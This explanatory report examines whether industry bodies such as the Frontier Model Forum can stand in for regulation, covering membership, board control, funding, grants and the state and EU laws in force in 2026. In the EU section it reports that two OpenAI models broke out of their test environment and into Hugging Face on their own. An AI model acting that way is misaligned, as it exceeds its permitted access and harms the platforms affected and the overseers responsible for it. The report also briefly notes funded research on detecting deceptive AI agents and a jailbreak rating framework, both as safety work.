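# Industry-led frontier AI safety bodies and whether self-governance can stand in for regulation

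## What these bodies are and what they might replace

An industry body is an organisation that companies found, fund and govern, and that deals with their own conduct. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Its main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit trade association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023. In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reported to be planning another, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would regulate its members as well as advise them. No law requires developers to join either one.

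Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders' joint announcement, gave the FMF four objectives: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with governments and researchers, and support for applications such as early cancer detection and climate adaptation. The applications have since gone. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three mandates:

- to identify best practices and support the development of standards;
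- to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security;
- to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information.

The work centres on large threats to public safety, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyber attacks. Members fund the FMF through fees and have representatives on its board. The FMF says it does not lobby. Neither document mentions a power to inspect or punish members.

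The FMF has a narrower membership and deals with a narrower range of dangers than several other bodies with similar-sounding aims. The Partnership on AI brings companies together with charities, universities and news organisations to discuss AI's effects on society. MLCommons is an engineering consortium that builds shared benchmarks for AI systems. The Coalition for Secure AI, which technology companies launched in 2024, writes guidance on protecting AI software from attackers.

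### Why competitors would cooperate

Some safety knowledge is worth more to the industry than to any one company in it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a reliable test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon costs $10 million to develop and saves each of five developers $4 million. No developer would pay for it alone, but if the five split the bill, each would spend $2 million to save $4 million.

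AI developers also partly share a reputation. The public and legislators may not distinguish finely between chatbot companies, so after a disaster at the most careless developer, even the most careful could lose customers and face harsher laws. That gives the careful ones a reason to raise the others' standards.

Competition also discourages longer testing, because a company that holds back a model for another month may lose business to a rival that does not. If every developer waits the same month, nobody loses ground. But each would do better still by releasing early while the rest wait, and each knows the others have the same incentive. A company that releases early in this way is a free rider, because it gains from others' restraint, or from the industry's good name, without holding back itself.

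These motives call for bodies of different strength. An advisory body can pool research well enough, since members have little to gain from ignoring a useful test. Holding every company to a delay is much harder. Someone must be able to check whether companies have kept their word and penalize those that haven't, and companies that would prefer to stay outside must join. In 2023 the FMF's founders spoke mostly of pooling expertise. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, came closest to addressing the problem of competition when she said that AI companies should "align on common ground".

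### A ladder of arrangements

Several arrangements lie between a company setting its own rules and a state setting them. The table orders them roughly by how hard it is for a company to withdraw.

| Arrangement | Example | Who sets the rules | What a company risks by breaking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single company's policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company, which can also rewrite them | Bad publicity |
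| A joint body that gives advice | The FMF | The members together | The other members' disapproval |
| A pledge to a government | The 2023 White House commitments | Companies and officials, by agreement | Embarrassment and official displeasure |
| A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | FINRA, for US brokers | The organisation, under a public agency | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the trade |
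| Co-regulation | Illinois's frontier AI law | The legislature, with private auditors checking compliance | State penalties |
| A statute with a public regulator | The EU AI Act | The legislature | Fines and removal of the model from the market |

The policy on the lowest rung is usually a frontier AI framework, a published document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. The White House commitments were voluntary public pledges, which no law obliges a company to make or keep. DailyAI's *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum* names the seven companies that had agreed to them when the FMF began: Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta and Inflection.

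A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes rules for its own industry and can punish members who break them. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, does this for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Because the Commission must approve its rules, FINRA fits equally well under co-regulation, where private bodies write or check rules and a public authority approves, supervises or enforces them. Illinois combines public and private roles differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), explains that the state requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance.

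A higher rung doesn't always mean stricter content, since a demanding company policy can require more than a weak statute. An arrangement can also move up the ladder, as company frameworks did when states began to require them by law.

### What standing in for regulation would require

A voluntary body can be useful without replacing regulation. It may spread a good testing method, or warn its members of a new kind of attack, and leave the rest to government. The claim that it can stand in for regulation is much stronger, because the body would then have to do what people expect of a law. Those expectations can be stated as five tests.

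- Coverage: the rules reach every developer whose models could do serious harm, including those that would rather not take part.
- Standards: the rules are definite enough for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept them. A duty to "test responsibly" fails here. A duty to withhold a model that passes a stated danger threshold until stated safeguards are in place would meet the test.
- Checking: somebody other than the company looks at what it did, with enough access to find out.
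- Sanctions: breaking a rule costs the company more than it gains by doing so.
- Public accountability: people outside the industry can read the rules, learn how companies have performed and challenge the decisions of whoever is in charge.

Statutes can fail these tests too. A law may exempt the wrong companies, set a fine that a large firm would hardly notice, or go unenforced for lack of staff. A fair comparison between voluntary bodies and laws therefore has to include the defects of both, whether they already exist or are only possible.

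### The law as of December 2026

Frontier developers are already subject to some binding rules, and the European Union has the fullest set. The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, although three states have passed their own laws, so the question of whether self-governance can replace regulation is most pressing there.

The EU's AI Act has bound the providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on its model and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*,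 2026).

The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrections and impose fines. The Yicai journalist 高 (2026) goes through these powers article by article in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An amending law has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but enforcement against model providers began on schedule.

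The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The EU's formal powers have not always given it timely information. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own outside their test environment, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高).

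California's SB 53, the first of the American state laws, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to publish transparency reports about their safety testing. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, according to MultiState (2025). The law targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as about fifty or more people killed or seriously hurt, or at least $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

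New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the details. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heavier duties again begin at $500 million in annual revenue. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, but only 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which the public may never see. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold and a far smaller share for the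 largest developers.

To prepare to enforce the RAISE Act, New York opened a registration portal in November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later its attorney general announced a dedicated unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its audit requirement doesn't start until 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

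These state laws require a large developer to describe its safeguards and its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but let the developer choose the thresholds. New York can penalise a developer for failing to comply with its own framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI), defends mandated transparency as the right starting point, on the ground that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. If that is right, someone still has to work out what a good framework contains, and an industry body is one candidate.

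The main federal instrument is the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous only for its knowledge of biology would not qualify. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

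Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain US approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export control law, which normally governs transfers of sensitive technology. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from the public, and they returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

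Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He had made this case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step amounts to licensing, he argued, but a company that has watched a competitor lose its product will treat a government request as a requirement. The two episodes fit that reading, but there are only two, a few weeks apart, and OpenAI agreed to its limits without a formal order. They are clearer evidence of how much pressure the government can apply than of a settled rule.

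Outsiders cannot easily tell what the government now expects of developers. The administration reportedly finalised the voluntary framework in early August but had still not published it when Conner wrote in mid-October. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

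## Who may join and who controls the board

The FMF publishes its conditions of membership, whereas the White House has not published equivalent conditions for its testing framework. The FMF's conditions matter most for the test of coverage, because only members have made commitments to the FMF, although anyone can read its advice.

### The admission criteria

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists five requirements for applicants. The first is evidence that the company has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. A "frontier" model is one that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous capabilities. If a leading developer releases a record-breaking model in January 2026, a rival can qualify with a weaker model until January 2027, provided it beats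 everything older. After that, it has to beat the January model too. The Forum says it chose a definition wider than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute.

The applicant must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. In practice this means a frontier AI framework, which every member has, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Publishing a framework does not distinguish members from non-members, however. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also covers Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42, which are outside the FMF.

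Next, the company must show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". This is the only criterion that bears directly on a decision to release a model. It requires only that a delay be possible, so a company whose reviews had never delayed a release could meet it. The FMF does not specify a level of danger at which a review must stop a release.

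The fourth requirement is evidence that the company supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties and independent studies of AI's effects on society. The criteria don't specify how much support is enough, or how much access an outside evaluator should get. Finally, the company must commit to taking part in the FMF's workshops and to helping to fund its work for at least three years.

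A company must meet all five requirements to join, but the published criteria include no later check that members still meet them and no procedure for expelling those that don't. A company could qualify with a demanding framework and weaken it a year later without breaking any published condition.

The membership page gives applicants an email address but no information about who judges them. The best evidence is the FMF's tax filing for July 2023 to June 2024, reproduced on the website Siviq, in which the FMF wrote that voting members have "the exclusive right to appoint members". That could mean that only the existing member companies admit new ones, but the FMF was answering a question about who elects the board, so it may have meant board members. It also reported that no governance decisions were reserved for the member companies or needed their approval, which suggests that the board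 handles admissions. The practical difference is small because the member companies choose the board, so a developer that wants to join has to satisfy its competitors either way.

### Members and absentees

Amazon and Meta joined the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 20 May 2024. The FMF's *Publications*, a dated list of its announcements and papers up to September 2026, records no company joining or leaving since. Its executive director named the same six companies to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

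Meta's membership after that date is somewhat uncertain. In November 2026 the FMF released a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Ferreira (2026) reported on the release on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* quotes executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but nobody from Meta. The FMF did not say that Meta had left, and Meta may be missing simply because it had little to do with the project. Meta is probably still a member, but the June testimony is the last firm evidence of it.

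The non-members include xAI, which develops the Grok models. It published *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026) under its new name, SpaceXSI. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and also a model developer, is not a member either, nor are Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada or any Chinese developer.

The FMF has announced admissions but no refusals, so outsiders can't tell which of these companies, if any, applied. The likely reasons for their absence differ. Cohere might have trouble meeting the capability requirement, since it "has struggled to keep pace" with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Fortune, April 2026). The obstacle for the Chinese developers is more political. Meserole warned in his testimony that foreign rivals could speed up their own AI programmes through adversarial distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs on a large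 scale and against its owner's terms. He mentioned that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had been accused of doing this to American models. The FMF's members share confidential information about threats to their systems, and they are unlikely to want to share it with a company they regard as one of those threats.

The absence of xAI and Mistral is more awkward for a safety body. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which belongs to the FMF. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades reflect its reviewers' judgement of good practice. The grades also do not show that membership makes a company safer, since requiring a safety record for entry would keep weak performers out even if the FMF had no influence on anyone. They do suggest that some of the companies the FMF would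 most need to reach are not members.

The US government has assembled a wider group. When the White House invited companies to review its draft testing framework on 4 August 2026, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and some smaller firms attended, according to Fortune (2026). That process is also voluntary, but a company has stronger reasons to accept an invitation from a government that can restrict its exports.

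### Who sits on the board

The FMF has a single class of voting members, and each member company appoints one director. In its 2023–24 filing, the FMF reported five voting board members and described four as independent. The term is misleading here, because on an American tax form it means roughly that the organisation neither employs the director nor does significant business with them. An executive of Google or Microsoft therefore counts as independent of the FMF even though their employer funds it.

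Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* names six directors, one from each member.

| Company | Director | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director of AI Policy and Governance |
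| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six directors hold posts in policy or global affairs, and none has a title that suggests running a safety research team or deciding when a model is ready for release. This need not hurt the FMF's technical work, since working groups of specialists do most of it, but it does affect what a director can promise. A head of policy can agree that testing for biological risks is good practice, but someone else in the company will usually decide whether to postpone a launch because of the results. In the first year, the FMF reported that its directors spent an average of one hour a week on the role.

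The board has no seats for the public, academics or any group that might suffer from an accident. Each director must sign a conflict-of-interest statement every year, and some must disclose their financial interests and family ties. This policy can help identify a director who steers a contract to a relative, but it doesn't address the more obvious conflict that every company's representative works for a business that the FMF's advice might slow down.

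The founders of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) originally planned to bring in outsiders. In their launch text, *Our purpose*, they promised to set up an advisory board "over the coming months" with members from a range of backgrounds. The FMF repeated the promise in October 2023, when it appointed Meserole (Reuters, 2023). In 2024 it still said on its website that a global advisory board, with members from universities and civil society, would inform its work. By September 2026 that sentence was gone, and the page mentioned only the operating board of company representatives. The annual report doesn't list an advisory board either.

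Even a working advisory board would have had less power than a minority of outside directors, because a board can ignore its advisers. Outside directors vote, see the board's papers and can threaten to resign.

### What outside seats can achieve

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook (now Meta), four of the FMF's six members, were among the companies that founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. They promised a board with equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate directors. The first outside directors, named in January 2017, included people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the MacArthur Foundation and the University of California, Berkeley.

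Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It had joined hoping to influence how companies behave. In its resignation letter, it wrote that civil society's role in the organisation was shrinking, and that it had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically.

One resignation doesn't prove that the mixed board failed, and many non-profit groups stayed. But Access Now's complaint points to a problem that changing the FMF's board would not fix. The Partnership's directors controlled its programme but had no authority over what Facebook or Google released. Outside directors could likewise press the FMF to admit a competitor or publish an unwelcome finding, but they couldn't make a member act on the finding.

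Board members from outside the industry would be valuable mainly for public accountability. At present, the public has no one on the board who could object to a decision or alert people to one they might oppose.

### The cost of leaving a developer out

Any voluntary body that requires a good safety record will leave out the companies with the worst records, which would either fail or choose not to apply. If it drops the requirement, those companies get a vote. With one director per member, every admission also dilutes the influence of the more cautious companies, and a body that decides by consensus can adopt only what its least willing member will accept. Membership may then do harm by letting a careless company benefit from the others' good reputation, as free riders did in the chemical industry.

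An example with invented numbers shows how incomplete coverage limits the reduction in risk. Suppose that six developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is about 6%. Five of the six then form a body and each halves its own risk.

| Situation | Risk at each of the five members | Risk at the sixth developer | Total, approximately |
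|---|---|---|---|
| No body | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| Five join, the sixth carries on as before | 0.5% | 1% | 3.5% |
| Five join, the sixth gains ground and doubles its risk | 0.5% | 2% | 4.5% |
| All six join | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3% |

If the outsider carries on as before, leaving it out makes little difference, because the body still reduces risk by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3 under full coverage. The loss is larger if the outsider free-rides by cutting corners to stay ahead and deploying its models more widely while the members hold back. If its risk doubles as a result, the net reduction is only half of what full coverage would bring. An increase to 3.5% would cancel out the members' reduction entirely.

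The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the outsider starts out no riskier than the members. A starting risk of 3% is more realistic if the entry requirements have screened out careless companies, and it makes the initial total about 8%. If the five members then halve their own risk, the total is still about 5.5%, and more than half of that comes from the outsider, which has made no commitments.

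Non-members may also adopt an industry body's safety methods. The Frontier Model Forum publishes most of its guidance, so a non-member can copy a good test without paying for it, which might slightly reduce the risk from its models. Non-members seem most likely to copy methods that are cheap to adopt and least likely to copy long delays before release, so narrow membership weakens a body that tries to set the pace of development more than one that shares research.

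### The charge of a cartel

Companies on the outside worry instead that the insiders will write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, made this charge on 13 September 2026 in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few dominant Silicon Valley companies defining them for the whole world while also deciding how fast the technology should advance. He argued that they were using fear to obtain exemptions from competition rules, and he called the result "a cartel by any other name". Two days later OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Gomez was criticising the companies' broader ambition to set rules, but the FMF's membership raises the same concern.

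Gomez's main precedent is the credit-rating industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating firms official status in 1975, because its rules on capital depended on trustworthy grades for bonds. By his account, it never published criteria for how another firm could earn that status, and 25 years later there were still only three. The companies whose bonds they graded paid their fees, and the firms went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. His other example is a 1985 exemption from European competition law. Carmakers lobbied for it by arguing that cars were too complex and too important for safety to let just anyone sell and service them.

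The comparison with rating agencies only partly fits the FMF. The FMF does publish its membership criteria, although competitors apply them. More importantly, a company can sell a model without belonging to the FMF, whereas an unrecognised rating firm could not offer ratings that counted under the Commission's rules. That would change if a law, an insurer or a government buyer began to require membership of an industry body, or its approval. Closed entry was also not the only problem with the rating agencies. Bond sellers chose and paid their raters, so more agencies might just have given them more chances to find a generous one.

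Gomez and the companies he criticises all have an obvious interest in the outcome, because Cohere competes with them. Even if agreements between those companies comply with competition law, a body can still unfairly favour its founders. For instance, a requirement for very expensive testing might be reasonable on safety grounds but burden Cohere far more than Google.

The usual defence is that only frontier developers know enough to do the work. They run the largest models, see the attacks on them first and employ many of the people who understand them. The FMF says it bases its work on its members' technical and operational expertise. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a related argument in July when he proposed a body to test the most powerful systems before release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*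 (2026), he wanted industry to provide most of its funding so that it could attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for computing power.

This is a good argument for including developers, but a weaker one for giving them every vote. Much of the relevant knowledge lies outside AI companies, as the FMF's own projects show. The FMF invites outside biosafety experts to its working groups. A research fund that the FMF's founders helped finance supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical laboratory problems. People at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation rather than an AI company, built the test.

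Private standard-setting doesn't have to be closed. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) favour private standards as the most promising way to govern AI, but they mean standards developed by consensus in an open process with many kinds of participant. The FMF has moved slightly in that direction by letting anyone comment on its jailbreak ratings until 21 December 2026. It will then revise the method in consultation with its members.

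## Who pays and what the money buys

The companies that choose the FMF's directors also pay for its work. Its budget limits what it can do, and relying on so few funders may make it hard for the FMF to criticise any of them.

### Income and spending

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported operating revenue of $2.0 million for fiscal year 2024, which ran from July 2023 to June 2024, and $3.0 million for fiscal 2025. The FMF does not publish its membership fee, but about $500,000 per member would explain both totals, since it had four members for most of the first year and six in the second. The tax filing on Siviq offers some support for this estimate, because the FMF was still owed payments of exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024. The estimate assumes equal fees, but the FMF might charge larger companies more. Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, may also have paid something towards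 the first year.

In that first year the FMF spent $1.03 million, barely half of its income.

| Item, July 2023 to June 2024 | Amount | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $401,888 | 39% |
| Legal fees | $202,278 | 20% |
| Advertising | $165,105 | 16% |
| Travel | $73,882 | 7% |
| Everything else | $183,267 | 18% |

The FMF had hardly any staff to pay. Its executive director started in October 2023 and the next employee in March 2024. It did not itemise its legal fees, but it was drafting its governing documents at the time, and competitors that exchange information need advice on competition law. It also did not explain its advertising, which cost twice as much as the wages of everyone below the executive director. American tax law allows trade associations to lobby, but the FMF indicated on the form that it had spent no more than $2,000 on lobbying, consistent with its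 public statement that it does none.

No later tax return seems to be public. For fiscal 2025, the FMF has published its revenue of $3 million and a percentage breakdown of its spending, but not the total it spent. Programmes accounted for 61% of spending, up from 55% the year before, while administration fell from 42% to 35%. If the FMF spent all of that revenue, programmes cost about $1.8 million.

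These are small sums for the companies involved. A $500,000 fee would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer that only just met the $500 million threshold in California's and New York's laws. OpenAI has given far more, £5.6 million (roughly $7 million), to a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The fund supports research on how to make AI systems behave as intended, and the institute put the money available at £27 million. OpenAI's contribution alone is more than the FMF's revenue for its first two years combined.

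A budget of $3 million can pay for a small staff, expert working groups and regular guidance, but hardly for a team that tests every new frontier model from six companies. The members could easily afford such a team, so the FMF's size reflects the job they have given it.

### The AI Safety Fund

The FMF made no grants from its own accounts in its first year. In October 2023, its founders had helped set up a separate fund for outside researchers, the AI Safety Fund. The FMF puts the fund at $12 million in its annual report and at "$10 million+" on the fund's web page, *AI Safety Fund*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, as did the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Neither document gives the size of each contribution, so it is unclear how much of the money came from industry.

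In the first round, 12 recipients shared $4 million for work on biosafety tests, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to detect deceptive AI behaviour. In the second, announced in December 2025, 11 recipients shared more than $5.2 million. The average grant rose from about $330,000 to about $475,000. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the winners, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build monitors that detect when an AI agent is secretly pursuing its own aims, and Morgan State University received money to compare how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI.

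The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, which would leave at most $2.8 million of the $12 million. The FMF intends to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research. Its executive director said more than $10 million had been allocated, and the difference may be running costs or grants made outside the two rounds.

The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran the fund at first, and an older version of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) page described it as "administered independently". The FMF took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. A researcher who wants to expose weaknesses in a member's model may now have to apply to an organisation that the member helps to govern. The fund's second round still included such work, for example a project by the company Faculty AI to automate the search for biological risks.

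### A shared test and a laboratory trial

The fund's best-known product is probably SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Many of its 322 questions come with a photograph or microscope image and ask what went wrong in an experiment or what to do next. SecureBio chose problems whose answers are hard to find online. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* says that company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain the questions.

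Developers do use it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* ranks it among the three most common public benchmarks in the biological risk sections of developers' model reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that within a year Claude models went from scoring below world-class experts on the test to scoring comfortably above them. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic describing the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". Companies outside the FMF also benefit. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists xAI among the developers that have cited its tests.

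Developers that use the same test don't all report it the same way. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from three developers and found that all of them included some version of the virology test but gave different details about how it was used. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a smaller version with 279 questions and gives results only for the 107 that need no images. Human experts got 21.1% of those right. Readers comparing two companies' scores therefore have to check that both come from the same version of the test.

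A high score also doesn't prove that a model can help a beginner in a real laboratory. The FMF and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, helped pay for an unusually large experiment to investigate this. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using non-pathogenic stand-ins. About half had only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off.

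Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Developers have since replaced the models tested.

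The trial gives a rare view of how the FMF behaves when research it paid for could embarrass its members. The FMF had promised that an independent advisory board would review the results and decide whether and when to release them. But the FMF and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on that board, and the acknowledgements list Meserole, the FMF's executive director, among its members. The funders advised on the trial's design but had no authority over it, and the board approved publication.

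That counts only slightly in the FMF's favour, because the main finding suited its members. A harder test of the arrangement would be a trial in which a member's model made beginners competent at virology. The FMF would have a seat on the board deciding whether to publish, and there could be genuine security reasons for keeping some of the results private, which outsiders would struggle to tell from commercial ones.

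### How dependence on members could work

The simplest danger is that a member threatens to leave. If the six companies pay equal fees, losing one would cut the FMF's income by a sixth. At the end of June 2024, the FMF had net assets of about $975,000, nearly a year's spending at the time, but it had not yet received half of that money. Members must commit to at least three years of funding, which gives it some protection. If that term applied to the founders from the start, their commitments ended in July 2026, and those of Amazon and Meta will end in May 2027.

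Even without any threat from members, staff who know where the money comes from may choose topics that members will welcome. By the end of July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had listed 24 issue briefs, technical reports and research updates, mostly on biological risks, cyber attacks, security and the contents of frontier AI frameworks. None of the titles names a company or suggests a comparison of members' records. One brief covers adversarial distillation, which affects members' profits as well as safety.

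Such a list is consistent with dependence but doesn't establish it. The FMF's mandate is to develop shared practices for large-scale threats, so it would probably publish much the same papers if a foundation paid for everything. It might also keep quiet about members' failings however it was funded, because companies would be reluctant to share confidential information with an organisation that might use it to criticise them in public.

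Stronger evidence would be a draft that became weaker after a member objected, a project that staff dropped to avoid a dispute, or a company that stopped paying after an unwelcome report. Researchers could also compare the FMF's advice with that of independently funded groups on the same question to see whether the FMF consistently asks less of developers. There seems to be no public evidence of this kind against the FMF. That is only mildly reassuring, since drafts and fee discussions normally stay private and the FMF's first-year accounts had no independent audit.

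### What changed when polluters stopped paying their auditors

The best evidence on how much it matters who pays comes from Gujarat, India. Industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit an environmental audit to the state regulator every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

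The existing system sensibly required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could revoke their certification for false reports. But plants could choose a lenient auditor, and prices suggest that many did. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

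The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the audit found.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
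- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference was not simply due to the reform attracting more honest firms. Plants audited under the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

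Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they could not measure how much each contributed. They expected the changes to reinforce one another. Without repeat checks, for instance, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

The central pool would be the easiest feature for an AI industry body to copy. Members would pay into it and the body would pay the evaluators, so no company could punish a critical evaluator by withholding a fee. But the companies could jointly agree to shrink the pool because they would be funding it, whereas the researchers in Gujarat raised the money for theirs themselves.

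Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI than in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the study's first year, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks. Companies would also have reasonable concerns about who could access their most sensitive systems. A body could still choose evaluators at random from a short list that every member had approved for security, or rotate them regularly.

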